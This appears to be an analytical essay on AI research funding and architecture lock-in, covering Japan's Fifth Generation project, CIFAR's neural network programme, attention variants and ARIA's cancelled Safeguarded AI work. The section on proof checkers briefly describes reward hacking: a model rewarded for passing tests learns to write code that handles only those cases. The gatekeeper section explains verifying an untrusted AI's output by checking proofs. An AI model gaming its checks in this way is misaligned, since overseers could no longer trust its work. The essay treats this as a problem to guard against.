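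Finally, people come to depend on a programme's budget. In *The Technology Pork Barrel*, Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991) studied American programmes to develop commercial technology, including the attempt to build a supersonic airliner. According to a summary by the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes such spending, they argue that politicians have an incentive to treat technology programmes like other spending, as a way to reward constituents. A project with factories in many districts has many defenders, even if its engineers have found problems with the design.

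The Cato Institute also argues that supporters of a programme are reluctant to let many of its projects fail, because opponents will cite each failure as evidence against the whole programme. Managers therefore have good reason to avoid risky projects and to keep quiet about mistakes. This matters for research on a single architecture, where the most useful thing a manager can report may be that the architecture is becoming obsolete.

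Constituencies that benefit from a programme don't always manage to keep it funded. Congress stopped funding the supersonic airliner in 1971, before a prototype had flown. Such constituencies should also be weaker in AI safety research, since a programme the size of Safeguarded AI employs few voters. Embarrassment may do more to keep AI safety programmes going, because two governments that have announced a partnership, as Canada and Germany did with LawZero, can't leave it as quietly as one agency can cancel a contract.

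All of these ties usefully protect difficult research from changes of fashion. A funder that could drop any design at short notice would struggle to finish slow projects. Two artificial intelligence programmes, one in Japan and one in Canada, each made a long commitment to a particular approach, and they ended very differently.

### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. Engineers commonly counted four earlier generations of computers by their components, from vacuum tubes to chips with very many transistors. MITI wanted the fifth to be a new kind of machine that reasoned with knowledge, and early plans mentioned language translation and conversation with users. The ministry set up a central laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), under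 the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi. Japan's large electronics companies lent ICOT young researchers and built much of its hardware.

ICOT committed to logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions, and the computer works out what follows from them. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Mari's, and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Aiko is Mari's grandparent. Each such step is a logical inference. ICOT planned to build machines with up to about a thousand processors that would perform at least 100 million inferences a second, when the computers of the time performed tens of thousands.

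The bet on logic led to others. ICOT chose a logic language as the layer between the software and the hardware, and designed both to fit it. The institute built its own workstation, the Personal Sequential Inference machine, with its own operating system. Then it developed KL1, a language for parallel computing, and its industrial partners built several models of Parallel Inference Machine to run it, the largest with 512 processors.

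Combining logic programming with parallel computing meant losing part of what had made logic programming attractive. Prolog, the best-known logic language, tries one rule, and if that leads nowhere it goes back and tries another. This is convenient for the programmer but difficult to coordinate across hundreds of processors. KL1 therefore commits to one rule whose conditions hold and drops the alternatives. That made parallel work much easier, but programmers who wanted the computer to search through possibilities had to write the search themselves.

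The project cost about ¥54 billion over roughly ten years, or a little over US$400 million at the 1992 exchange rate. The government paid for nearly all of it. ICOT met many of its engineering goals, and its last machines were fast at logical inference, but few customers wanted them.

Commercial workstations had overtaken ICOT's specialised machines. Companies such as Sun sold general-purpose machines in large numbers and could spread the cost of each new chip over all of them. In the later 1980s, microprocessor speed grew by about 50% a year. At that rate, a specialised machine designed to be five times as fast as the workstations of the day would lose its advantage in four years, which is not long to design and build a new computer. American companies that sold specialised computers for Lisp, a language popular in AI research, lost most of their market in the same way. Arthur's theory fits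 this part of the story well, because general-purpose chips had the increasing returns and ICOT had chosen specialised hardware.

Other machines overtook ICOT's hardware. ICOT released its software free of charge in 1992, and a follow-up project produced a version of KL1 that ran on ordinary workstations. The software had few users, however, because interest in logic programming had faded and AI researchers were turning to methods that learn from data.

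The project's research on how to write programs for many processors did become part of computer science. One of its programs, a theorem prover called MGTP, helped to settle open questions in algebra about structures called quasigroups. The companies got back researchers with years of experience in advanced computing, though the value of this is hard to estimate because they would presumably have learned something elsewhere too. The project also frightened other governments, including those of the United States and Britain, into spending more on computing research, a large effect but not one that MITI had funded the project to achieve.

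The original plan was probably defensible in 1982. Logic programming was a respectable approach, Japanese companies had mostly followed American designs until then, and nobody knew how quickly cheap microprocessors would improve. The decision to build the final machines is harder to defend, because by the late 1980s specialised computers were clearly losing ground to general-purpose ones. ICOT wanted to learn how to program hundreds of processors at once, which it could not have done on a single workstation. But the later version of KL1 suggests that it was technically possible to study the same question on parallel machines built from commercial chips. It is less clear whether this was politically possible, since several manufacturers were already working on their own machines.

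### CIFAR's support for neural networks

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) was also founded in 1982. It is a charity funded by governments and private donors, and it brings together researchers who keep their university jobs. One of its early programmes, on AI and robotics, helped bring the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to Toronto in 1987.

In 2004 CIFAR started a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, directed by Hinton. Neural networks were out of favour, and most machine learning researchers preferred methods such as support vector machines, which had tidier mathematics and often worked better on the small datasets of the time. Networks with many layers were hard to train, and researchers had trouble getting papers about them accepted. The programme's members included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who now leads LawZero, along with people who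 studied biological brains and vision.

By most accounts the programme cost well under C$1 million a year. It paid for meetings, some research time and summer schools, while other funders paid for the members' laboratories. The Fifth Generation project spent dozens of times as much in an average year.

The first well-known result came in 2006, when Hinton and two colleagues showed how to train a deep network one layer at a time. Each layer learned patterns in the output of the layer below, without labels. The researchers then adjusted the whole network for a task. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a deep network in ImageNet, a contest in recognising photographs. The network's five best guesses did not include the correct label in about 15% of cases, against 26% for the best competing entry. Within a few years most research on computer vision had moved to neural networks, and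 language research followed.

The network that won in 2012 learned from labelled pictures with all its layers trained together, rather than one at a time. It used a simpler kind of artificial neuron and ran on two graphics chips made for computer games. The programme's first big technique was therefore already being replaced within six years. This did not harm CIFAR's programme, because it had never committed itself to that technique, and its members' skills and research question remained useful when the method changed.

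CIFAR's share of the credit is hard to measure because we can't know what would have happened without its meetings. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had worked on neural networks for many years before 2004 and would probably have continued. Hinton's students also needed a very large collection of labelled photographs, which another group had assembled, and chips that Nvidia had developed for gamers, and CIFAR paid for neither. The meetings most likely helped by keeping a scattered group in touch and persuading some young researchers that the subject had a future, which may have mattered a lot.

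### What separates the two cases

Canada committed itself to one approach just as Japan did. CIFAR's programme backed neural networks, and its leaders were at least as stubborn as ICOT's. In 2004 a sceptical official could have called the programme a refusal to accept defeat. While a programme is still running, it can be hard to tell admirable persistence from lock-in.

The size of the programmes mainly affected how much money a failure would lose. If neural networks had failed, CIFAR would have lost a few million dollars over a decade. A government could have funded twenty such programmes, each on a different unpopular idea, for much less than the Fifth Generation project cost. A small budget also attracts fewer people with an interest in defending it, and no factories get built around it. But size doesn't explain why one approach worked and the other did not, and some research is expensive,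 such as ICOT's work on machines with 512 processors.

Hardware explains more of what Japan lost. ICOT correctly predicted that AI would need parallel computing, since today's models run on thousands of chips at once, but it built machines so specialised for the wrong calculations that they were of little use for anything else. CIFAR could easily have made the same mistake. If it had spent its money in 2006 on chips designed for layer-by-layer training, they would have been out of date by 2012, even though neural networks had succeeded.

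A broad question such as "How can a network learn to perceive?" leaves room for many networks and ways to train them. ICOT also began with a broad question, but each decision narrowed it, from knowledge to logic, from logic to one language, and from that language to a set of machines. The later steps depended on the earlier ones, so the machines could fail if logic programming lost its appeal or if ordinary chips caught up, and both happened.

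Luck probably explains most of the difference in the final results. Nobody at CIFAR could have known in 2004 that sales of computer games would fund the hardware its members needed. The choice of cases also weakens the comparison. CIFAR's programme is famous because neural networks succeeded, and anyone who looks for small grants to unpopular ideas will mostly find the successes, because the failures left little more than a few papers. Two cases chosen for their outcomes can't show how often persisting with an unpopular idea succeeds.

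Such cases are better evidence about how much a programme can keep when its chosen design fails, because that depends less on luck. ICOT's researchers, its theorem prover and its work on parallel programs all outlasted its inference machines, which had almost no further use.

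## How often the leading AI architectures change

The Fifth Generation project and CIFAR's programme each ran for about ten years, long enough for many technical assumptions to fail. AI safety programmes usually last three to five years. Whether the leading architecture will change in that time depends on what size of change counts. Researchers have replaced the main type of network roughly once a decade, but some developers now redesign its attention mechanism almost every year.

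### The networks before the transformer

Convolutional networks led image recognition for about nine years after the 2012 ImageNet contest. In 2020, researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Within about a year, transformers held many of the best results. Some of the improvement credited to the new architecture, however, had come from better training. In 2022, a group from Meta and Berkeley gave a convolutional network newer training methods and some borrowed design details, and it matched vision transformers of similar size.

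The leading architecture changed faster in language processing. Recurrent networks, mainly long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which date from 1997, led machine translation from about 2014. Google moved its public translation service to one in 2016. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and by the end of 2018 transformers led most language tests. If a five-year public programme on recurrent translation systems had started in 2016, the architecture it studied would have been superseded in the programme's second or third year.

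These dates allow a rough estimate of s, the yearly chance of survival in the formula for development time. Counting images and language separately, the record covers about 26 years of leadership: nine for convolutional networks, four for recurrent networks, and thirteen for transformers (five in images and eight in language). The leading design was replaced twice in that time, or once every thirteen years, which makes s about 0.92. At that rate, a leading design would have about a 79% chance of lasting another three years and a 67% chance of lasting another five. But this estimate rests on only two replacements, both caused by the same invention, so the true value of s could easily be 0.8 or 0.97.

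### Changes inside the transformer

The transformers of 2026 differ a good deal from the original 2017 version. Mixture-of-experts layers are now standard in large open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. For example, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, according to *Kimi K3* (2026).

Attention has changed more, mainly because it uses so much computation and memory. An agent that writes software for hours can build up a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones and keeps a key and a value for every token in memory.

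Sparse attention keeps the whole list but reads only part of it. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a small extra component scores the text in blocks of 128 tokens. The main attention then reads only 16 blocks, including the current one, for a total of at most 2,048 tokens, or about 0.2% of a one-million-token context. On a test model with 109 billion parameters, the method performed as well as full attention and needed about 28 times less attention computation per token at that length.

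Linear attention replaces the list with a fixed-size state, like that of a state-space model. Kimi K3 uses a variant called Kimi Delta Attention. For each new token, it looks up what the state already holds under the token's key and writes in only the difference from the new value. The update is S ← S + β·k(v − Sᵀk)ᵀ, where S is the state matrix, k is the key, v is the value and β is a step size. This formula leaves out a term that makes old content fade. If the state already returns v for that key, the update changes nothing. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that another developer tested this variant against an older one in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters and found gains of about 2–6 percentage points in mathematics.

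But a recurrent layer may have lost an account number on page 3 of a contract by the time the user asks for it after page 400, while attention can still look it up. In a small-scale comparison, *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) replaced the attention in a Llama 2 model with Mamba-2, a state-space layer. Mamba-2 did much better than plain linear attention and nearly matched ordinary attention.

Many developers therefore build hybrids, which combine different types of layers. The bibliographies of *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) and *HydraHead* (2026) list four hybrids with state-space layers by Nvidia alone, from Nemotron-H (2025) to Nemotron 3 Super (2026).

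In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) traced 59 releases from 14 model families and could classify all but one. None of the six from 2022–2023 was a hybrid, compared with nine of 25 from 2024–2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026 up to late September. The trend is real, but these figures could exaggerate it. The researchers picked the releases by hand, and they work at Alibaba, which makes hybrids. They also count as hybrids models that only mix full attention with attention to nearby tokens. OpenAI had already used such a mixture in GPT-3 in 2020.

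All eleven models in their list of leading open-weight models from September 2026 keep some form of attention, but only one, K2-Horizon, uses full attention in every layer. In five of them, including Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen model, about three-quarters of the layers are recurrent. People can reasonably disagree about whether those five are still transformers.

Tan and colleagues also show that individual developers have changed direction several times:

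| Developer | Earlier models | Next | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Attention with compressed keys and values | Sparse attention, then a mix of sparse and heavily compressed layers (V4) | One sparse method that shares stored keys and values between layers (V4.1-Flash) |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Full attention | Three recurrent layers for each full-attention layer | The same in some models, three recurrent layers for each sparse one in another |
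| MiniMax | A mix of linear and full attention | Full attention (M2) | Sparse attention in 57 of 60 layers (M3) |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek replaced its model's attention mechanism, redesigned the connections that carry information between layers, and adopted a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. The company kept the transformer, made only minor adjustments to its mixture of experts, and left multi-token prediction unchanged (training the model to also guess tokens further ahead). With a context of one million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the attention memory that its predecessor needed.

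DeepSeek changed the design again within months. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a new attention method and a network split into two halves of 20 layers, so that most of a prompt has to pass through only the first half. DeepSeek also dropped multi-token prediction, which it had deliberately kept in V4, from the main training run.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

One developer, MiniMax, adopted a new kind of attention and then gave it up. Its Text-01 model, released in January 2025, mixed linear and full attention. Its M2 model, released that October, used full attention in all 62 layers.

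MiniMax (2025) explained why in an online article. The mixed model had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The engineers devised a measure of this weakness and improved the model until it seemed to catch up, but they did not know whether the measure would still predict real performance in a bigger model. Linear attention was also harder to run because it was more sensitive to rounding and lacked mature software for reusing computations when the same text came up again.

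*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives figures for a related experiment with sliding-window attention, in which some of the attention covers only nearby tokens:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
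| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Retail customer service (τ²-Bench) | 62.3 | 67.5 |

The last two rows come from a later stage of training. On short texts the two designs were about equal, and the sliding-window model was better at some tasks. It did much worse on long texts, which matter most for agents.

Xiaomi's engineers reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). They report that sliding-window hybrids matched or beat full attention once the model was able to give little or no attention to any token. MiniMax had already ruled out the lack of this ability as the cause of its own trouble. A more likely explanation is that MiniMax had tried to convert a model that began its training with full attention. Its engineers found that some important attention patterns form early in training and hardly change afterwards.

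In late 2025 many people took MiniMax's decision as proof that more efficient attention had failed. Scholak (2025), whose team was building hybrids, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not said so. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* attributes several of the problems to implementation rather than to a limit inherent in every more efficient method. In June 2026 MiniMax used sparse attention in nearly every layer of M3, which supports this reading at least for sparse attention. A funder that committed to MiniMax's January 2025 design would have been out of step with the company by October, and one that committed to full attention in October would have been out of step by the following summer.

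### What the leading companies do not publish

The detailed evidence so far comes from companies that release their models' parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full architectures of their best models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 confirmed that it was a transformer but gave almost no other details. Google has described some Gemini models as mixture-of-experts transformers but has not published a layer-by-layer account. Outsiders have to infer the rest from open models, research papers, prices and response times.

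Even experts can get these inferences wrong. MiniMax's engineers, who build large language models, wrote that they were "pretty surprised" by the structure of gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

Open models are close enough in capability to be useful evidence. codepointer reports in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that Kimi K3 scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, compared with 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. So a model in which most layers are recurrent can come close to the best closed models, though this does not show that the closed models are built the same way. Engineers at the leading companies know which designs are coming next, but a public funder usually has to plan without that information.

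### Diffusion models and world models

Diffusion language models can be very fast. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion, shown in May 2025, roughly matched one of the company's small models at coding but did clearly worse on difficult science questions. Training diffusion models also takes a lot of computation. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) takes its title from an earlier estimate that a diffusion model needs about sixteen times as much computation to predict text as well as a model that writes one token at a time. But some researchers have found that diffusion models gain more from repeated training on the same text, which could become an advantage if developers run short of new text. No published result seems to show a diffusion model matching the best ordinary language models overall.

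Yann LeCun, who belonged to CIFAR's neural network programme and was later Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that language models will ever reach human-level intelligence. His company, AMI Labs, works on world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, for instance after a robot moves its arm. TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026) reports his view that language models are limited, especially as a basis for systems that must work reliably in the real world.

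LeCun has given several reasons in talks. One is that errors accumulate. If each token has an independent chance e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−e)ⁿ, which is about 0.7% when e = 0.001 and n = 5,000. Another is that text contains too little information, since a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He also argues that a system must predict the consequences of its actions to plan, and that it should predict them in an abstract form rather than forecast every pixel or word.

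LeCun's argument about errors has become much less convincing, because it assumes that a model cannot notice a mistake and go back, and developers now train models to do both. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 completed 88.3% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which require an agent to carry out many steps on the command line. His argument about data is stronger, but people born blind become intelligent with far less visual input, and many language models now learn from images too. He is most convincing about planning in the physical world, where a robot cannot always undo a mistake.

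World models have had some success in robotics. In June 2025 Meta's V-JEPA 2, which had learned mostly from video, planned how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in a laboratory that was not in its training data. This is very different from writing software or answering legal questions, and no common test compares world models with the best language models across their full range of uses.

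The transformer may survive even if LeCun is right. He disagrees with the language model companies mainly about the training objective and the system design, and V-JEPA 2 uses a vision transformer. The leading systems could learn from video, plan in an abstract space and produce no text, and still have attention heads.

### Will the transformer last?

Some people with a large stake in the transformer expect a successor. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as betting that an undiscovered architecture would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs. Dubach adds that some of the transformer's weaknesses are mathematical. For example, the computation needed for full attention grows with the square of the input length. But several developers have reduced this computation by using less than full attention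 while keeping the transformer.

Arthur's increasing returns partly explain why the transformer might last. Chips, software and training methods have developed around attention, and MiniMax's trouble with immature software shows what a rival architecture has to overcome. Transformer developers can also adopt a rival's best ideas. State-space models began as a possible replacement for the transformer, and developers now often use them as one kind of layer alongside attention. Such borrowing can keep the transformer in use for a long time, though eventually little of the original design may remain.

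The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that one will. Traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market, have put his chance of winning at 64%. On a similar Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), 19 forecasters gave 98%. The two figures may come from different dates, and neither group is large. People may also disagree about what "Transformer-like" means, because a model such as Kimi K3 could count for either side. The deadline is less than three months away, so neither forecast is much use to a programme that will run until 2030.

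### Training methods and capability

A model's abilities can change substantially while its architecture stays the same. DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 less than a month later. R1 used the same architecture and started from V3's parameters, but DeepSeek trained it further with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, V3 solved about 39% of the problems and R1 about 80%.

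MiniMax likewise improved its models after M2 while keeping full attention and the same basic network through M2.7. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* attributes most of the models' practical ability to later training on agent tasks. DeepSeek, by contrast, redesigned much of the network for V4.1-Flash but introduced no new algorithm in the later stages of training, where it changed mainly the data.

Often no one can tell how much of an improvement came from the architecture and how much from the training. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 uses its resources about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but credits the gain to the architecture, training and data together. One Manifold trader gave up a bet against the transformer after deciding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on improving reinforcement learning instead.

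A more capable model of the same architecture can make publicly funded research obsolete just as a new architecture can. A government might fund a team for three years to build a tool that finds security flaws in software, and a company's next transformer might then find the same flaws when a user asks it to. Other research depends more on how a model is trained than on its network. For example, research on monitoring written reasoning is more likely to become obsolete because of models that reason without writing text than because of sparse attention. A funder watching only for new architectures would have missed R1, because DeepSeek had published R1's network the month before.

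## The Safeguarded AI programme and work that companies would do anyway

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set aside £18 million of its £59 million to train AI models to describe parts of the world mathematically and prove things about them. In 2025, before ARIA had chosen anyone to do the work, the programme's director concluded that commercial models would soon do much of it anyway.

His question was about additionality, the difference between what happens if a funder pays and what would have happened if it hadn't. The funder can observe only one of these outcomes, so it has to estimate the other. ARIA makes this estimate a condition of funding, since each of its programmes must aim at something that would be unlikely to happen without ARIA.

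Suppose a public team could finish a tool at the end of 2027, and the tool would be worth £5 million a year to its users for ten years. How much value the funding adds depends on what companies would do anyway. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate what a funder might have believed at two different times.

| What companies do | Value the public tool adds | Probability, judged in 2024 | Probability, judged in 2025 |
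|---|---|---|---|
| Never build an equivalent | £50 million | 70% | 10% |
| Release one a year later | £5 million | 20% | 20% |
| Release one first | £0 | 10% | 70% |
| **Expected value added** | | **£36 million** | **£6 million** |

If the tool costs £18 million, the same tool is a good purchase under the first set of beliefs and a bad one under the second. A real calculation would include more factors. The public tool might be open to everyone while the company's stays secret, which adds value even if the company finishes first. A strict funder would also subtract the value of what the researchers would otherwise have done with their time.

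### How the gatekeeper was to work

ARIA's original thesis for the programme pointed out that an evaluation puts a finite list of questions to a model. A dangerous answer reveals a problem, but a clean result shows very little, because users will phrase things differently or connect the model to other software in ways nobody tried. Expert testers who try to provoke bad behaviour face the same difficulty and cost more. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted instead a guarantee that covers every starting condition within a defined range, even if there are infinitely many.

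Balancing an electricity grid was one of the uses that ARIA had in mind, and it makes the plan easier to follow:

1. Engineers, helped by AI assistants, write a world model, which is a mathematical description of the relevant part of reality. For a grid, it would cover the power stations, lines and batteries, how demand varies, and how uncertain all of this is.
2. They write a safety specification that states what must not happen and how improbable it has to be. ARIA's own example is a limit on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
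3. A powerful AI system in a secure environment designs a controller for the grid. It also produces a certificate, a piece of mathematics meant to prove that the controller meets the specification.
4. A simple program checks the certificate. If the proof holds, the controller can run. If verification fails, a more cautious backup controller takes over.

A typical certificate would prove that, for every state that satisfies condition A at time t₀, the probability of outcome B at time t₁ is at most p. ARIA called the combination of model, specification and checks a "gatekeeper".

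The plan depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Factoring 8,051 by hand takes some patience, for example, but anybody can confirm that 83 × 97 equals 8,051. The proof can therefore come from an AI system that is untrustworthy and impossible to understand, as long as the checker is sound.

The proof covers the model of the grid, and the real grid may behave differently. If the engineers forget to model how power lines sag in hot weather, there can still be a blackout even if the proof is flawless. ARIA knew this, so it wanted people to audit the world models and software to watch for incoming data that no longer fitted them.

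### What Technical Area 2 was to build

ARIA divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to answer a possible objection. Technical Area 1 would build the languages and software for writing models and checking proofs, to answer people who think nobody can define real-world safety formally. Technical Area 3 would apply the method in settings such as power networks, to answer people who think the economy would only ever adopt ordinary AI.

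Technical Area 2, the machine-learning part, was aimed at sceptics who accept that safety can be defined but doubt that an AI system with safety proofs could compete. Its four objectives were for AI models to turn human knowledge into formal world models, reason about those world models without contradicting themselves, verify that a proposed plan was safe, and train controllers that performed well and had a safe backup. ARIA planned for the team to fine-tune several copies of existing frontier models, which means training them a little further for particular jobs. The application teams would then use the results and measure how good they were.

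ARIA planned to give the whole £18 million to one non-profit organisation in the United Kingdom, for work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Companies and universities could not hold the grant themselves, but they could set up an affiliated non-profit to hold it. The winner needed pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders. Much of the research would have stayed secret, because a system that can plan and prove its way to a goal is also useful to people with bad goals. ARIA expected the organisation to keep most inventions as trade secrets, according to an earlier notice, *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*. Applications could include up to ten pages on the technical questions and up to forty on how the organisation would govern itself.

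ARIA set aside £1 million to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals. It also reserved the right to choose nobody.

One of the technical questions was about additionality, although ARIA didn't use the word. Applicants had to propose measures of success, find out how well off-the-shelf tools already did on them, and predict the scores over two years, allowing for the general improvement of AI. An honest answer would have shown how much of the progress ARIA would be paying for and how much would happen without its funding.

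### The cancellation

Applications were due on 1 October 2025, and ARIA planned to notify the winner before the end of the year. On 28 November it published an interview in which Dalrymple explained why there would be no winner.

According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), every frontier model in the previous twelve months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that many of the capabilities the programme needed would arrive soon "by default", so a dedicated team looked much less valuable than it had at the start. He told two colleagues that he would more likely than not select no one. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked whether they could just stop. Dalrymple had not realised he was allowed to stop so close to the deadline. ARIA's chief executive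 agreed in a single call.

This account comes from an interview on ARIA's own website. Disappointing applicants could also explain why Dalrymple expected to choose nobody, and an agency has little reason to mention that in public. But the reason he gave is plausible, because the trend covered four or five models in a row and ARIA had warned applicants from the beginning to allow for progress elsewhere.

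Evidence about software has mostly supported Dalrymple's forecast. ARIA's revised thesis of May 2026 cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself. The testers estimated that this would take a human engineer two to seventeen weeks. Writing formal models and proofs is similar work, and companies that sell coding assistants have strong reasons to improve at it. They have less reason to train a grid controller with a proven limit on the chance of a blackout, because few of their customers would pay for one. Dalrymple's forecast covered "many" capabilities, but ARIA cancelled all four objectives, so it may have dropped some research that nobody else will do. The tooling teams have kept part of that research, including work on ways to certify systems too complicated for a hand-written proof.

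ARIA moved the £18 million to Technical Area 1, now called Tooling, to make the toolkit broader and finish it sooner. Applications is now Technical Area 2, so that label refers to different work in documents from before and after the change. By May 2026 ARIA had allocated all the money for tooling. The programme still ends in late 2027.

Under the 2025 schedule, the non-profit would have approved the toolkit's requirements in May 2026 and taken over maintenance of its code in autumn 2027. Since the cancellation, somebody else has to do both, and ARIA says it is still working out how to maintain the open-source tools after 2027.

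### The agreement that became less likely

The revised thesis gives a second reason for changing the programme, unrelated to what AI models can do. ARIA had hoped that governments and companies would agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. By 2026 it thought a timely agreement was less likely, so it turned to making society more resilient to attacks and accidents.

The original hope rested on a simple game-theory model. In it, whether rivals would accept such an agreement depended on how many years of research the safe route would take and how much of unrestricted AI's economic value they could earn in the meantime. ARIA assumed that decision-makers expected about 30 years and 3%. At those values the game is a deadlock, in which each side would rather go ahead even if it were sure that everyone else would hold back. A successful programme was supposed to change the expectations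 to about 13 years and 6%, which would turn the game into a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate as long as it trusts the others to do the same, so an agreement can hold without anyone acting against their own interests.

If ARIA is right that the agreement is now unlikely, even a perfect gatekeeper might have gone unused for this purpose, though a power company could still have bought one. But ARIA links the £18 million only to the speed of AI progress, so the lower chance of an agreement probably would not have ended the machine-learning work by itself.

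### Overtaken before it started

ARIA cancelled the work because it expected general models to overtake it, not because any architecture had become obsolete. Dalrymple would have had the same reason to stop even if the leading architecture had not changed between 2024 and 2027. The team would have fine-tuned whichever frontier models were available, and a model made mostly of recurrent layers would have served as well as an ordinary transformer if it reasoned equally well.

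General progress is particularly likely to overtake gains from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning improves a model as much as nine months of general progress would, the fine-tuned copy leads for nine months, and then a new model matches it without any special training. The team can fine-tune the new model too, so its training data and methods stay useful longer than any one copy. But the team has to keep paying to stay ahead, and the largest companies have far more to spend.

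The cancelled work also belonged to a safety programme mainly because of what ARIA wanted to do with it. Most of the product would have been capabilities in modelling, reasoning and planning, which companies develop because customers want them. The case is therefore weaker evidence about other kinds of safety research, such as finding out why models deceive people, where a more capable model doesn't necessarily provide the answer.

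### Why the proof tools kept their value

Progress in commercial AI models made the machine-learning strand look redundant, but it made the toolkit look more useful, because models that write more proofs increase the need for a program that checks them. In economic terms, commercial models are a substitute for the strand and a complement to the toolkit. ARIA expects the toolkit to benefit companies too, because they could use it to train their next models in formal reasoning.

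A proof checker also gives feedback that a model can't easily exploit. If a developer rewards a model for code that passes a hundred tests, the model may learn to write code that handles only those hundred cases. A proof has to cover every case. The specification then becomes the weak point. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a model could prove it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. As AI agents take over the proofs, people have to focus more on finding such omissions, and ARIA funds a separate group of projects on tools that help them do it.

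Some evidence suggests that results of this kind last. DARPA's HACMS programme used formally verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, that withstood expert attackers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. The main seL4 proof was completed in 2009, and the system is still in use. However, the proof took about twenty person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, which explains why most software has no such proof. ARIA is betting that AI will reduce this work. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as an early demonstration, since power grids and water systems now use the internet for signals that once had their own wires. ARIA now takes proposals for such security-critical software on a rolling basis, and the teams it funds will work in eight-week cycles.

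It is less certain that the toolkit needs public funding than that it would be useful. If it would be as valuable to AI companies as Dalrymple thinks, they could pay for one themselves. Companies do sometimes fund such tools. Lean, a popular program for writing and checking proofs, began at Microsoft. ARIA would presumably answer that no company has reason to build a common system for engineers, regulators and rival AI models in every industry and then give it away. That is probably true of the full plan, but less likely to be true of its individual parts.

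The toolkit could also become tied to its own design. ARIA is betting on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, as the common basis for models of very different systems. Theorists specify a language, and software teams then build the storage, proof checking and user interfaces around it. Japan's Fifth Generation project similarly chose one logic language and made everything else fit it. ARIA's version would be cheaper to abandon because it is open-source software that runs on ordinary computers. It also depends fairly loosely on AI. The software teams are designing for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. If people stopped using such agents, many of the design choices would be pointless, but the proofs would remain correct.

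### What companies leave undone

The cancellation could make public funding of AI safety look unnecessary, since companies supplied what the government was about to buy. The usual reply is that companies undersupply research whose benefits go mostly to other people. The size of the shortfall depends on how much of the benefit they can keep. Suppose a piece of research costs £10 million and is worth £100 million to society. A company that keeps 20% of the benefit gains £20 million and does the research, so a public grant adds little except perhaps speed. A company that keeps 5% would gain only £5 million and doesn't do it, so a grant could add nearly all of the research's value.

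Making a chatbot less likely to flatter its users is probably closer to the 20% case, because flattery annoys customers and embarrasses the company. A method that lets outsiders check a company's safety claims is closer to the 5% case, and the company may even prefer that it didn't exist. These shares also change over time. When companies began selling AI models as programmers, reliable code became a product, so they had more to gain from research on correctness.

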